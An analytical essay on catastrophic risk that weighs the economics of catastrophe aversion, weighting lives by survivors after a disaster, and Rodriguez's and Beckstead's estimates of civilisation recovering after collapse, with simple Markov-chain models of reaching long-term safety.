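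### Steeper or flatter: the economists' dispute

Economists have studied whether one large accident is worse than many small ones that together kill the same number of people. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same average. The opposite preference is catastrophe acceptance, and a person who cares only about expected deaths is neutral.

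A case with two people shows what is at stake. In the shared-fate lottery, one coin toss decides whether both live or both die. In the one-victim lottery, the coin decides which of the two dies and the other always lives. Each lottery has one expected death, and each person has a 50% chance of dying in both. Let the badness of d deaths be d^g, where g sets the shape of the curve. Then

- the shared-fate lottery has an expected badness of ½ × 2^g;
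- the one-victim lottery has an expected badness of 1.

If g = 1, the curve is straight and the two lotteries are equally bad. If g = 2, the curve steepens as deaths increase, and shared fate is twice as bad as the other lottery. If g = 0.5, the curve flattens, and shared fate is only about 0.71 times as bad. The value of g also determines how much reducing severity helps. With g = 2, halving the death toll removes 75% of the badness, while halving the probability removes 50%. Rheinberger and Treich report an estimate of 0.84 from an experiment on road accidents. At that value, halving the toll removes only 44%, so halving the probability is slightly better.

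The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for giving extra weight to very large losses. He compares three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths: a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, a 50% chance of 400, and a certainty of 200. Sunstein would deal first with the threat to 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population when he wrote, because he thinks losing them would be much worse than a million separate losses of 200.

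Some European safety regulators build a similar preference into their rules. They draw a line on a logarithmic graph that limits how often accidents of each size may happen. If the line has a slope of 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. Rheinberger and Treich object that these limits lack a good theoretical basis.

The best-known theoretical result counts against catastrophe aversion. *Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) showed that anyone who judges risks by the number of deaths, and also prefers to share risk equally, must prefer a more spread-out distribution of the number of deaths. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. Giving each an independent 50% risk is fairer and keeps the expected number of deaths at one, but it creates a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does. A person who wants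 both fairness and small accidents therefore has to trade one against the other.

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that the conflict depends on the two risks being independent. The one-victim lottery gives each person a 50% risk and never kills both, because one person's death guarantees the other's survival. Independence also describes global catastrophes poorly, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would threaten billions of people through the same event. Keeney's theorem is therefore a weak reason to reject catastrophe aversion for disasters of that size.

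Another argument for a flatter curve appeals to fairness in outcomes. If everyone lives or everyone dies, nobody is worse off than anybody else. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2010) defends a family of criteria that take this equality into account. To apply them, we find the level of wellbeing that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as each possible outcome, and then average those levels across the outcomes.

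One way to account for inequality is to score a living person 1 and a dead person 0, average the square roots of the scores, and square the result. One survivor and one victim are then equivalent to two people at 0.25, so the one-victim lottery is worth 0.25. The shared-fate lottery has equal chances of being worth 1, if both people live, or 0, if both die. Its average value is 0.5, so it ranks higher.

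Applied to all of humanity, this formula ranks a 50% chance of extinction as better than the certain death of half the world. It does so because it counts only a fixed set of people and leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Someone who accepts even a modest version of the total view will reject this ranking. Fleurbaey's approach is more persuasive for risks at a factory or on a railway, where thousands of generations don't depend on the outcome.

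The economist Thomas Schelling raised a similar point about grief. If a family of four must fly and one of four aircraft has a hidden defect, each member has the same chance of survival whether they fly together or apart. Flying together almost eliminates the risk that some of them will have to mourn the others. This reasoning also has strange implications on a global scale, because a disaster that killed half of humanity would leave 4 billion people to mourn, whereas extinction would leave none. When a catastrophe has survivors, their grief is a good reason to count more than just the deaths, but the absence of mourners is no reason to consider extinction mild.

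Catastrophe aversion also conflicts with the principle, which many economists accept, that society should not prefer one option to another if every individual is indifferent between them. Both people face a 50% risk in either lottery, so neither has a selfish reason to prefer one. The two lotteries also have the same sum of individual utilities and the same result in a standard cost-benefit analysis. Rheinberger and Treich show that a rule can be sensitive to catastrophe only if it violates this principle or others like it, but they leave open whether society should be catastrophe averse.

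Experimental results mostly point to acceptance. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate for choices about lives, 13 indicate acceptance, three indicate aversion, and three are mixed. In one survey about the London Underground, 20% of people agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

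But the answers depend heavily on the wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One programme had a certain result, and the other gambled between saving everyone and saving nobody. When the options were described in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. When the same options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain result.

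Results can also reverse between samples. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1% risk of death for each member. Of the 118 participants, 100 preferred the certain death, the less catastrophic option. When L. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin later repeated the test, 42 of 53 preferred the shared risk.

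Most of these experiments use scenarios with fewer than 1,000 deaths, far fewer than in a global catastrophe. One explanation for the flat curves is "psychophysical numbing", people's tendency to feel less about each additional death as the number grows. Such a limit on human feeling isn't a reason to think the billionth death matters less than the first.

Sunstein's argument is stronger, but much of its appeal comes from what 200 million deaths would do to the survivors. Courts, insurers and governments might stop working, and more people would suffer or die as a result. An analyst can count those effects directly, but giving each death more weight as well would count them twice.

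### Weighting lives by the number of survivors

If saving a life after a catastrophe also helps civilisation to recover, each life may be worth more when fewer people are left. Grilo (2024), in *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, gives this idea a mathematical form and then argues that it favours ordinary life-saving. In his model, r is the population at the start of a year divided by the population at the end. If nine people in ten die, r is 10. Large values of r are rare, and Grilo assumes that their probability follows a power law:

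density of r = a × r^−(a + 1)

The density is the probability per unit of r near a given value. The tail index, a, sets how quickly the probability falls, and a smaller index makes extreme catastrophes more likely.

Grilo also assumes that the long-term value of saving a life is proportional to r, so a life counts ten times as much when a tenth of the population is left. He takes this from Carl Shulman's argument about a drowning child 10,000 years ago, when the world had about 7 million people, a thousandth of the population when Shulman wrote. Shulman supposes that saving the child added a ten-millionth to the world's economic output for 20 years. That would have brought all later progress forward by 1/500,000 of a year, or about a minute. With 7 billion people alive, that adds up to 14,000 years of life, 700 times the 20 years that the child gained.

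Multiplying the value of a life by the density of r gives

r × r^−(a + 1) = r^−a

which falls as r rises. To find a, Grilo uses the XPT's forecasts for the years to 2100. The tournament's generalists, known as superforecasters, put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people at 9.05% and the chance of extinction at 1%. The experts' figures were 20% and 6%. Losing 10% of people corresponds to r = 1.11. The XPT's extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors corresponds to r = 2.02 million, for a projected population of 10.1 billion. The tail index is therefore

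- for superforecasters, ln(9.05 / 1) / ln(2.02 million / 1.11) = 0.153;
- for experts, ln(20 / 6) / ln(2.02 million / 1.11) = 0.0835.

At r = 1,000, one person in a thousand survives and each life counts a thousand times as much as in normal times. On the superforecasters' figures, the density is about 2,900 times lower, so the product is 34.8% of its value in normal times. On the experts' figures, it is 56.2%. Grilo suspects that the XPT overstated the risk of extinction. With his own guess of 0.1% by 2100, the index is 0.313 and the product is 11.5%. He concludes that saving lives in normal times does more for the long-term future than saving them in a catastrophe, and that an ordinary measure such as years of healthy life gained per dollar is a fair first approximation for all programmes.

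The argument is right that disasters should not be ranked by size alone, because larger ones are usually less likely. But its conclusion depends on comparing single values of r, and every real programme works across a range of them. A food reserve might help whenever between one person in 1,000 and one in 10,000 survived. That range is a thousand times as wide as the range from r = 1 to r = 10, which includes normal times and every loss of up to 90%. On the superforecasters' index, the deeper range is 34.8% as likely as the shallower one, but lives in it count a thousand times as much. A programme that saved one life anywhere in the deeper range would therefore be worth 348 times as much in expectation as one that did so in the shallower range. On Grilo's own, lower estimate of extinction risk, it would still be worth 115 times as much. For ranges of equal proportional width, milder catastrophes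 rank higher only if a is greater than 1.

Stan Pinsent made the general objection in a comment on Grilo's post, using wars as his example. Grilo replied that he was comparing lives saved in periods with different population losses, and that he thought density was the right measure for this. He later allowed that Pinsent might be right, since programmes that reduce war deaths may be better understood as acting on a range of death tolls. He also said that decisions should rest on detailed cost-effectiveness estimates.

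The model also assumes that the cost of saving a life doesn't depend on how many people die. Grilo argues that a severe catastrophe offers more opportunities to save people but that these are harder to prepare for, and he guesses that the two effects roughly cancel out. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt called this assumption "very questionable" in the discussion that followed.

Grilo's result would reverse, even for single values, if the value of a life rose slightly faster than in proportion to r. If the value grows as r^e, the product is r^(e − a − 1), which rises with r when e exceeds 1 + a, or 1.153 on the superforecasters' figures. Shulman's example concerns faster progress in a world that went on to grow, so it leaves out any effect on whether civilisation survives. David Denkenberger suggested in another comment that saving lives in a catastrophe could help prevent a collapse or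 a global totalitarian regime, and might lead to better values in future AI systems. If he is right, e could well be above 1.153. Grilo agreed that these effects could matter, but thought that the low probability of large losses would outweigh them.

### The logarithm of population

Weighting each life by the inverse of the population also gives a measure of severity for the catastrophe as a whole. Suppose the population falls from P to Q, and each death counts for one divided by the number of people still alive. The total is

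1/P + 1/(P − 1) + … + 1/(Q + 1) ≈ ln(P / Q) = ln r

so the badness of the catastrophe is the natural logarithm of r. Each halving of the population is equally bad. Falling from 8 billion people to 4 billion scores 0.69, and so does falling from 10,000 to 5,000.

This curve steepens continuously. A loss of 10% scores 0.11, 80% scores 1.61, 99% scores 4.61, and a fall from 8 billion people to 5,000 scores 14.3. The gap between losing 99% of people and having only 5,000 survivors is therefore about twice the gap between losing nobody and losing 99%. This agrees with Parfit's ordering without a separate term for the future.

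On a logarithmic scale, halving a death toll removes more than half of the badness, and the share removed is larger when the toll is higher. In a world of 8 billion, cutting deaths from 2 billion to 1 billion removes 54% of the badness, and cutting them from 99% of the population to 49.5% removes 85%. The earlier programme that halved a toll of 2 billion, in a catastrophe with a 5% chance, reduces expected badness by 0.0077. The programme that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 reduces it by 0.0014 if extinction means a fall to 5,000 survivors, or by 0.0023 if it means a fall to the last living person. Severity reduction still achieves more, but by a factor of three to five instead of more than 60.

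The formula fails at extinction because the logarithm becomes infinite when nobody is left. It also gives the loss of one of the last two people the same weight as the loss of 4 billion out of 8 billion, which is hard to believe. It is more reasonable for catastrophes that leave at least many thousands of people, enough to carry on a society. For catastrophes that leave fewer survivors, an analyst has to add the value of the lost future separately, which brings back the dispute between the total view and its rivals.

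### Whether a power law fits the worst catastrophes

Cotton-Barratt's main objection to the model was that a power law makes very large events unlikely by assumption, and that applying one to r comes close to ruling out extinction. In some fields, the largest events are much bigger or more frequent than the smaller ones would suggest. Researchers call these outliers "dragon kings". They tend to appear when the largest events are produced by a separate mechanism whose effects don't show up in the smaller ones. Cotton-Barratt thought that a powerful new technology could be such a mechanism. There are no data on catastrophes that killed most of humanity, so the choice of curve has to rest on theory.

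Grilo replied that some tails are thinner than a power law. He cited his own work on wars and David Roodman's analysis of solar storms. For annual war deaths as a share of world population, Grilo found a power law between 0.001% and 0.01%, more deaths than it would predict between 0.01% and 0.1%, and a much faster decline above 0.1%. Since real tails can depart from a power law in either direction, he considered a power law a decent assumption.

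Grilo also considered a fatter tail, in which r follows a log-uniform distribution. Every tenfold range is then equally likely, and the density is proportional to 1/r. Multiplying the density by r gives a constant, so the decline disappears even in his comparison of single values. He rejects this distribution because it would make losing 99.99% to 99.999% of people in one year as likely as losing 90% to 99%, and he thinks the smaller loss is more likely. That seems right for wars and volcanoes, but the XPT forecasts imply a distribution close to log-uniform. Each tenfold range is about 70% as likely as the one before with the superforecasters' index of 0.153, and about 83% as likely with the experts' index.

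Cotton-Barratt argued that it is prudent to worry about dragon kings as long as nobody can rule them out. Grilo answered that their mere possibility is not enough, and that assuming they are common enough to reverse his result would assume the conclusion. But Grilo's own estimates lend support to Cotton-Barratt. He puts the annual chance of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, and the chances from asteroids, volcanoes and terrorism lower still. He guesses that the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 is 0.1%, about two million times what his nuclear estimate implies over the same period, and he attributes essentially all of it to advanced AI. Past wars and natural disasters offer little guide to how many people such a new technology would kill.

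## Whether survivors would rebuild

Parfit's ranking of the two wars assumes that survivors of the 99% war would rebuild civilisation. The long-term value of making a catastrophe less severe depends on whether survivors would rebuild and how their chances of doing so vary with the death toll.

Civilisation recovers from a collapse, the worldwide loss of industrial society, if it returns to roughly today's level of technology. Preventing a catastrophe removes the whole chance that civilisation never recovers from it, while reducing the death toll removes only the difference between that chance at the higher toll and at the lower one. The chance could therefore be large enough to make prevention valuable, yet so similar at every toll that reducing severity would barely lower it.

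### Beckstead's argument

Nick Beckstead's case for a dual focus, in his GiveWell post, depends on f being high enough to matter. It has two premises: level 1 events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, are much more likely than extinction (level 2), with AI as a possible exception, and civilisation might not fully recover from a level 1 event. He concludes that the two levels threaten the long-term future about equally. If p1 is the probability of a level 1 event and p2 the probability of a level 2 event, the two threats are equal when

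p1 × f = p2, so f = p2 / p1.

If level 1 events are 50 times as likely, an f of 2% is enough. Beckstead doesn't estimate f, which he calls highly uncertain, but he guesses that recovery is "significantly more likely than not". His standard for full recovery is demanding, since an advanced world with worse values or a permanent tyranny wouldn't meet it.

Forecasts from the site Metaculus fit the first premise, including the exception for AI. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) used them to estimate how many people different disasters might kill this century. The last column below gives the value of f at which the two threats would be equal. It assumes that every loss above 95% ends in extinction, which makes Beckstead's conclusion harder to reach.

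| Cause | 10% to 95% of people killed | More than 95% killed | f needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 9.2% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Synthetic biology | 8.7% | 0.9% | 10% |
| AI | 2.4% | 7.2% | Impossible (300%) |

The AI row is somewhat suspect. Grilo notes that the same forecasters gave a 4.2% chance that any cause at all would kill more than 95% of people, which is less than they gave for AI alone.

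Beckstead's most general reason for the second premise is that nothing comparable has happened to a modern civilisation. The 1918 influenza killed 3% to 5% of the world's population, and neither world war killed more than about 4%. The Black Death killed a much larger share, but it came before the rapid progress of recent centuries and so could not have interrupted it. Beckstead compares humanity to someone tending a sapling who knows little about trees, and so couldn't be confident that cutting off 40% of the branches would leave the tree's eventual growth unchanged. This uncertainty is a good reason not to set f at zero, but it doesn't help us choose between 0.5% and 10%, and on the forecasts above, his conclusion about nuclear war requires f to be near 4%.

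Historians also disagree about why progress happened. David Christian told Beckstead that some form of industrialisation was almost inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between people and generations. He pointed out that four regions of the world with little contact had developed along similar lines, but warned that many historians distrust claims of inevitability. Joel Mokyr thought the Industrial Revolution depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, and that nobody would have invented antibiotics or digital computers without it. Both were talking about the first industrialisation, whereas survivors of a collapse would already know that antibiotics and computers are possible. Mokyr's view is therefore worrying mainly if survivors lost the scientific culture as well as the technology.

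According to Beckstead, science depends on experienced researchers who teach students skills that no textbook contains, and on institutions that support them. Only a limited number of places are strong in innovative science. If a catastrophe hit those places hardest, progress might stall for decades or never resume. During a long stall, another disaster could cause human extinction, or people could burn the remaining fossil fuels before finding a replacement.

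This mechanism is plausible, but it depends on who dies at least as much as on how many. A pandemic that killed 20% of people everywhere would leave most universities with most of their staff, while a war that killed 5% of humanity might destroy most of the world's leading laboratories. If Beckstead is right that science is fragile, protecting a few research centres and their staff could help recovery more than a large but evenly spread reduction in deaths.

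A catastrophe might also have some good effects on the long-term future. It could frighten people into preparing for worse ones, or delay dangerous technologies until societies were wiser. Beckstead doubts that these benefits would outweigh the harm, though he admits he can't formally justify this judgement. The 1918 influenza encouraged work on pandemics but did nothing to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons, and a catastrophe could set back institutions as much as technology.

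Even if Beckstead is right, his argument supports prevention more than severity reduction. Suppose f were 5% after any catastrophe that killed more than 500 million people. Preventing such a catastrophe would then matter a great deal to the long-term future, but reducing its death toll from 4 billion to 1 billion would not change f.

### Whether collapse would lead straight to extinction

Luisa Rodriguez, who also estimated famine deaths after a nuclear war, may have spent more time on this question than anyone else, according to *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (Rodriguez, 2020) examines one part of f, the risk that survivors die out within about a generation, in three scenarios. Rodriguez states her conclusions in words such as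 "very unlikely", and Grilo gives the numerical ranges she attached to them.

| Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Below 0.01% |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and severe climate change, such as a nuclear winter | 1% to 10% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure and temporary climate change, for example after a nuclear and biological war | 10% to 30% |

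In the mildest scenario, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, 4 billion people would use up the stored food within about a year, and she expects them to fight over it until only 10 to 100 million were left. Leftover supplies would then keep the survivors alive for a "grace period" of perhaps a year to a decade while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. Many would already know how to farm, because between 1 and 2 billion people live by subsistence farming today.

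On these figures, a disaster that initially killed half of humanity would kill about 99% in total if collapse followed. Almost half of those deaths would come from the failure of food, water and power systems. Keeping those systems running could therefore save more lives than halving the initial toll, and it would spare the survivors from rebuilding from almost nothing.

In the 90% scenario, a nuclear winter would cool the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C, making ordinary farming impossible across most of it. The Southern Hemisphere would cool by only 5 to 10°C, so people in places such as New Zealand and Australia could probably still grow food. Rodriguez expects hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of people to survive the famine and fighting. She estimates that fallout from a US-Russia war would be lethal on up to 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land, which could kill many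 people but not everyone.

With 800,000 survivors, some groups might be too small to avoid inbreeding. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people. If the survivors lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the land, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. She thinks enough bands would meet, unless fear of infection or violence kept them apart for a generation. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

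She checks these judgements with a simple calculation. If there are n groups of survivors, and each has an independent probability q of dying out, then

chance of extinction = q^n.

For 800,000 survivors, this gives:

- 800 groups of 1,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out: about 1 in 3,000;
- 80 groups of 10,000, each with a 90% chance: about 1 in 5,000;
- 80 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance: 45%;
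- 8 groups of 100,000, each with an 80% chance: 17%.

Rodriguez considers 90% the highest plausible figure for a group of 10,000 and 80% the highest for a group of 100,000.

Rodriguez estimates a 10% to 30% risk of extinction after 99.99% of people have died. The 1-in-5,000 figure is easy to mistake for this estimate, which is hundreds of times higher. A writer on great-power war said her calculation showed that the risk would exceed 1 in 5,000 only in cases like these. The writer agreed to edit the passage after a reader objected that Rodriguez had considered only fairly direct routes to extinction. The passage had also used her figures in a discussion of existential risk, which is broader than extinction.

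Most of that gap must come from the assumption that groups fail independently, or from survivors crowding into a few places. Rodriguez acknowledges that a nuclear winter would affect every group to some extent, and that survivors confined to one region of Australia could all die in the same disaster. If a single event had a 15% chance of killing every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 15% however many groups there were. The formula shows that separate local failures are unlikely to end humanity, but it doesn't estimate how likely a shared failure is.

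Rodriguez also leaves out permanent dystopias, a second catastrophe, and centuries of stagnation that end in extinction. She calls her work a first step and reports how long she spent on each part, such as 5 to 10 hours on food and water in the mildest scenario and about one hour on the threat of natural disasters to 800,000 survivors. Her reasons for thinking humans hard to wipe out are good, but the difference between 1% and 10% rests on very little research.

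### The historical record

Societies have recovered from many catastrophes, but none of these was a worldwide industrial collapse. Estimates of the Black Death's toll range from about a tenth of the world's population, in a script by the video channel A Happier World based on the collapse chapter of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, to Beckstead's 17% to 45%. Europe lost between 25% and 60% of its people and took about two centuries to regain its former population. The survivors often did well. A reader pointed out to Beckstead that wages rose sharply and serfdom declined in England and Western Europe. But these were farming societies, and a village that lost half its people could still feed itself, while a modern city that lost half the operators of its power grid might not be able to.

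In a more modern case, the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90% of the city's buildings, yet some trains were running within days and the population was back to its earlier level within a decade. Wiblin and Harris report that Rodriguez was surprised by the speed of this recovery but warned that the analogy is imperfect. Hiroshima could draw on supplies and workers from the rest of Japan, while the survivors of a global collapse would have no such help.

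Many places also recovered quickly from the world wars, but the same reader noted that the First World War arguably worsened the 1918 influenza and helped to cause the Second World War. If catastrophes tend to come in clusters, excluding second catastrophes, as Rodriguez does, leaves out a large part of the risk.

Regional collapses are more numerous but harder to interpret. Roman's *Theories and Models* cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. An empire can collapse in this sense while most of its people live on under smaller governments, so the fall of Rome is weak evidence about mass death. The city of Rome took about 1,400 years to regain its peak population. The Americas come closer to a 90% death toll, since epidemics after European contact killed perhaps nine in ten indigenous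 people. But Europeans were seizing the land at the same time, so nobody can tell how well the survivors would have recovered on their own.

*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) reviews an archaeological study by Riris and colleagues that used radiocarbon dates to track regional populations over the past 30,000 years. Most declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. Societies that had suffered more declines recovered faster. Jehn infers that modern civilisation might recover slowly because it has been through few declines.

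Jehn also estimates that humanity would need about 5,000 years to industrialise again if it had to restart from hunting and gathering, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to build up social complexity and 500 to industrialise. The second figure is the typical time Wand and Hoyer found in their study of 23 regional histories. The estimate assumes a stable, warm climate and that each step happens at all. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial society is likely if the environment is not too badly damaged, but he is unsure whether industry would return.

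Most scholarship on collapse is about why societies break down. In the collection *How Worlds Collapse*, for example, Luke Kemp's chapter is about how inequality and extractive hierarchies make societies fragile. Haydn Belfield's chapter is about recovery. In a comment on the script by A Happier World, Belfield summarised his conclusion that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, but neither can be ruled out. He thought it more important to ask what ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world.

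### Industrialising a second time

Farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age, so survivors who lost it could probably develop it again in a suitable climate. Industry began only once, in Britain, and then spread. Rodriguez considers the implications in a 2022 draft, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* Some economic historians think that the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising, which would make Britain's success less of a fluke. Others think industrialisation required a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. A single case can't settle the question, because the world was so connected by the eighteenth century that industry spread before a second, independent industrial revolution had time to occur.

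Rodriguez expects survivors to rebuild 3 to 90 times faster than humanity first developed, because they would have books, tools and machines to copy. Her best guess is that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range is 1,000 to 33,000 years. She assumes that survivors would fail only if a natural disaster wiped them out first, and she puts that risk at 1 in 870,000 per year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. At that rate, the risk is about 0.01% over 100 years and nearly 4% over 33,000 years. This is roughly how she arrives at a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery.

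Those odds are much less secure than they look. The calculation leaves out all human-made dangers, including engineered pathogens and leftover nuclear weapons, and it assumes that a society with enough time will eventually industrialise. When Rodriguez posted the draft, she added a note warning that parts of it were probably wrong and saying that she had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to today's levels.

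Depleted fuel is the best-known physical obstacle to rebuilding. Britain industrialised with easily accessible coal, and people have since burned much of that kind of coal. A Happier World warns that if it runs out, 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise, and gives this as an extra reason to close coal plants soon. Rodriguez replies that plenty remains near the surface. In 2018 the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. Survivors could reach the coal there without advanced technology. They could also use charcoal, which is renewable and burns hotter than coal but is harder to obtain in large amounts.

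This reply is convincing for one recovery, provided that the survivors live near the remaining coal or can transport it. It is less convincing for repeated collapses, and Rodriguez herself doubts that the resources would last through many. Other materials are less of a problem. Miners have used up many of the richest ores, but Jehn notes that survivors could melt down the refined metal left in ruins. Most of the accessible volcanic sulphur is also gone, but survivors who had relearned enough chemistry could make sulphuric acid from pyrite, a common mineral.

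Knowledge may be harder to keep than fuel. People in the Torres Islands of Vanuatu lost the ability to build seagoing canoes, and after Rome fell, builders largely forgot how to make concrete for many centuries, although the Pantheon was still standing. Rodriguez answers that survivors today would have books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and about 80,000 of them are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Survivors could learn germ theory and crop rotation from a book fairly easily, but not surgery or laboratory technique. Beckstead worried about science because it depends on skills like these.

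### How the chance of recovery changes with the toll

Some effects of a catastrophe, such as the time needed to regain the lost population, grow steadily with the number of deaths. Wiblin and Harris report Rodriguez's estimate that, at the growth rate of early farming societies, recovering from a 90% loss would take about 240 years. At the same rate, recovery would take 11 years after a 10% loss, 72 years after a 50% loss and 480 years after a 99% loss. But if natural disasters were the only threat during the recovery, even 480 years would add less than 0.06 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

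Other effects appear only when nearly everyone has died. To estimate when humanity would lose critical skills, Rodriguez asked, for instance, how many people with chemistry doctorates would survive. She found that many would remain after 99% of people had died, and she expected the loss of some critical jobs to become certain only at around 99.99%. Inbreeding becomes a concern at a similar point.

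The evidence strongly suggests that humanity would recover from a catastrophe that killed 10% of people. The Black Death killed at least that share on either of the estimates above, and no historical disaster of that size permanently stopped technological development. Beckstead's doubt remains, because none of these disasters struck an industrial world.

The only precedents for losing 50% of the population are regional. Rodriguez puts the chance that such a loss would lead directly to extinction at less than 0.01%, which seems reasonable for a disaster that leaves infrastructure and climate intact. Most of the experts she spoke to thought that critical systems would keep working somewhere. No comparable estimate exists for a disaster that kills half of humanity and also ruins harvests.

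The only precedent for a 90% death toll is the Americas, where conquest obscures whether the survivors would have rebuilt. Rodriguez's range of 1% to 10% applies to a world that also has wrecked infrastructure and a severely altered climate. Because her scenarios change these conditions along with the death toll, the rise from less than 0.01% may be due more to the nuclear winter than to the additional deaths. If so, emergency food production could do more for the long-term future than its effect on the death toll suggests.

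She gives no estimate for a 99% death toll, so the figure depends on how one interpolates. Grilo takes midpoints of 3.2% for the chance of extinction in the 90% scenario and 17.3% in the 99.99% scenario, and interpolates linearly between them, which gives 16% at a 99% toll. If the risk instead rose by the same amount with each tenfold fall in the number of survivors, the figure would be 8%. MacAskill's view, as A Happier World presents it, is more optimistic. He thinks 80 million survivors would probably avoid collapse and humanity would probably recover, though it might take centuries.

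The same problem affects the earlier comparison between a programme that halves a toll of 2 billion and one that makes extinction slightly less likely. Halving the toll has to lower f by 0.2 percentage points for the two to do equal good for the long-term future. Rodriguez puts the risk of direct extinction below 0.01% after a 50% population loss without other damage, so preventing direct extinction could supply at most a twentieth of that reduction. For a disaster that also brings infrastructure damage and climate change, Grilo interpolates linearly from no risk at zero deaths to 3.2% at 90% deaths. By that estimate, halving the toll lowers the risk by 0.44 points, more than twice the required reduction, but nobody has studied what happens between the two endpoints. For a disaster that leaves infrastructure and climate intact, nearly all of the programme's long-term value would have to come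 from preventing stagnation, a second catastrophe or a worse political order, and nobody has measured how much difference a billion deaths would make to those risks.

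## Models of the long-term cost of a collapse

Survivors who rebuilt civilisation to today's level of technology would face today's dangers again. They could make nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and they could collapse a second time or die out. Long-term value depends on whether humanity ever reaches safety, a condition in which nothing is likely to end civilisation or set it back. The long-term cost of a collapse therefore depends on how much it would lower the chance of reaching safety.

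### States and cycles

*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, by the Effective Altruism Forum user Arepo, offers three models of the route to safety. Each is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them.

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Life of the kind we value ends before it can escape the death of the sun |
| Survival | People struggle to stay alive in the years or decades after an extreme catastrophe |
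| Preindustrial | Technology from before the first industrial revolution |
| Industrial | Industry, but no means of wrecking civilisation |
| Time of perils | Weapons or other technology that could wreck civilisation, as today |
| Multiplanetary | At least two self-sustaining settlements, far enough apart that one could survive some disasters that destroyed the other |
| Interstellar | Self-sustaining colonies around at least two stars |

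Arepo counts the interstellar state as safe, because few disasters could reach every colony and any technology that could do so would probably have appeared earlier. Arepo treats permanent stagnation and unrecoverable tyranny as paths on which humanity never becomes interstellar and eventually dies out, rather than as separate states.

In the cyclical model, the probabilities are the same on every attempt, so a preindustrial society has the same prospects whether it is the first or the fifth.

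A much smaller chain shows what follows from this. It is not one of Arepo's models, and its numbers are invented. From the present, let s be the chance of reaching safety without a collapse and c the chance of a collapse, with extinction as the only other outcome. After a collapse, r is the chance of recovering to a position just like today's, and survivors who don't recover never reach safety. If V is the chance of eventually reaching safety, then

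V = s + c × r × V, so V = s / (1 − cr).

With s = 0.6, c = 0.2 and r = 0.9, V is 0.6 / 0.82, or about 0.73. Immediately after a collapse, the chance of safety is rV, or about 0.66. A collapse lowers the chance of safety by V − rV = (1 − r)V, while extinction lowers it by V. The collapse is therefore 10% as bad as extinction, which is the value of 1 − r.

The values of s and c affect how much is at stake but not this ratio. If every attempt has the same prospects, the ratio depends only on the chance of recovery, which is disputed. MacAskill, whom Arepo quotes, puts that chance at 95% or more with today's natural resources, and below 90% if people use up the easily accessible fossil fuels. A collapse would then be at most 5% as bad as extinction in the first case and more than 10% as bad in the second.

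### When later attempts are harder

The ratio changes if a rebuilt civilisation has worse prospects than the present one. Let k be its chance of safety divided by today's. The loss from a collapse is then (1 − rk) times the loss from extinction. With r = 0.9 and k = 0.8, and holding the original V fixed, this is 1 − 0.72 = 28% of the loss from extinction, nearly three times the 10% when k = 1.

Preventing a collapse preserves the 28% of the future's value that would otherwise be lost, while lowering the death toll of a collapse that still happens preserves only as much as it raises r × k. But fewer deaths might also prevent the collapse. The earlier programme that halved a toll of 2 billion had to preserve 0.2% of the future's value to match the programme that made extinction slightly less likely. If a collapse reduces the future's value by 28%, halving the toll would preserve that much by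 lowering the chance of collapse by 0.7 percentage points. If a collapse reduces it by only 10%, the chance would have to fall by 2 points.

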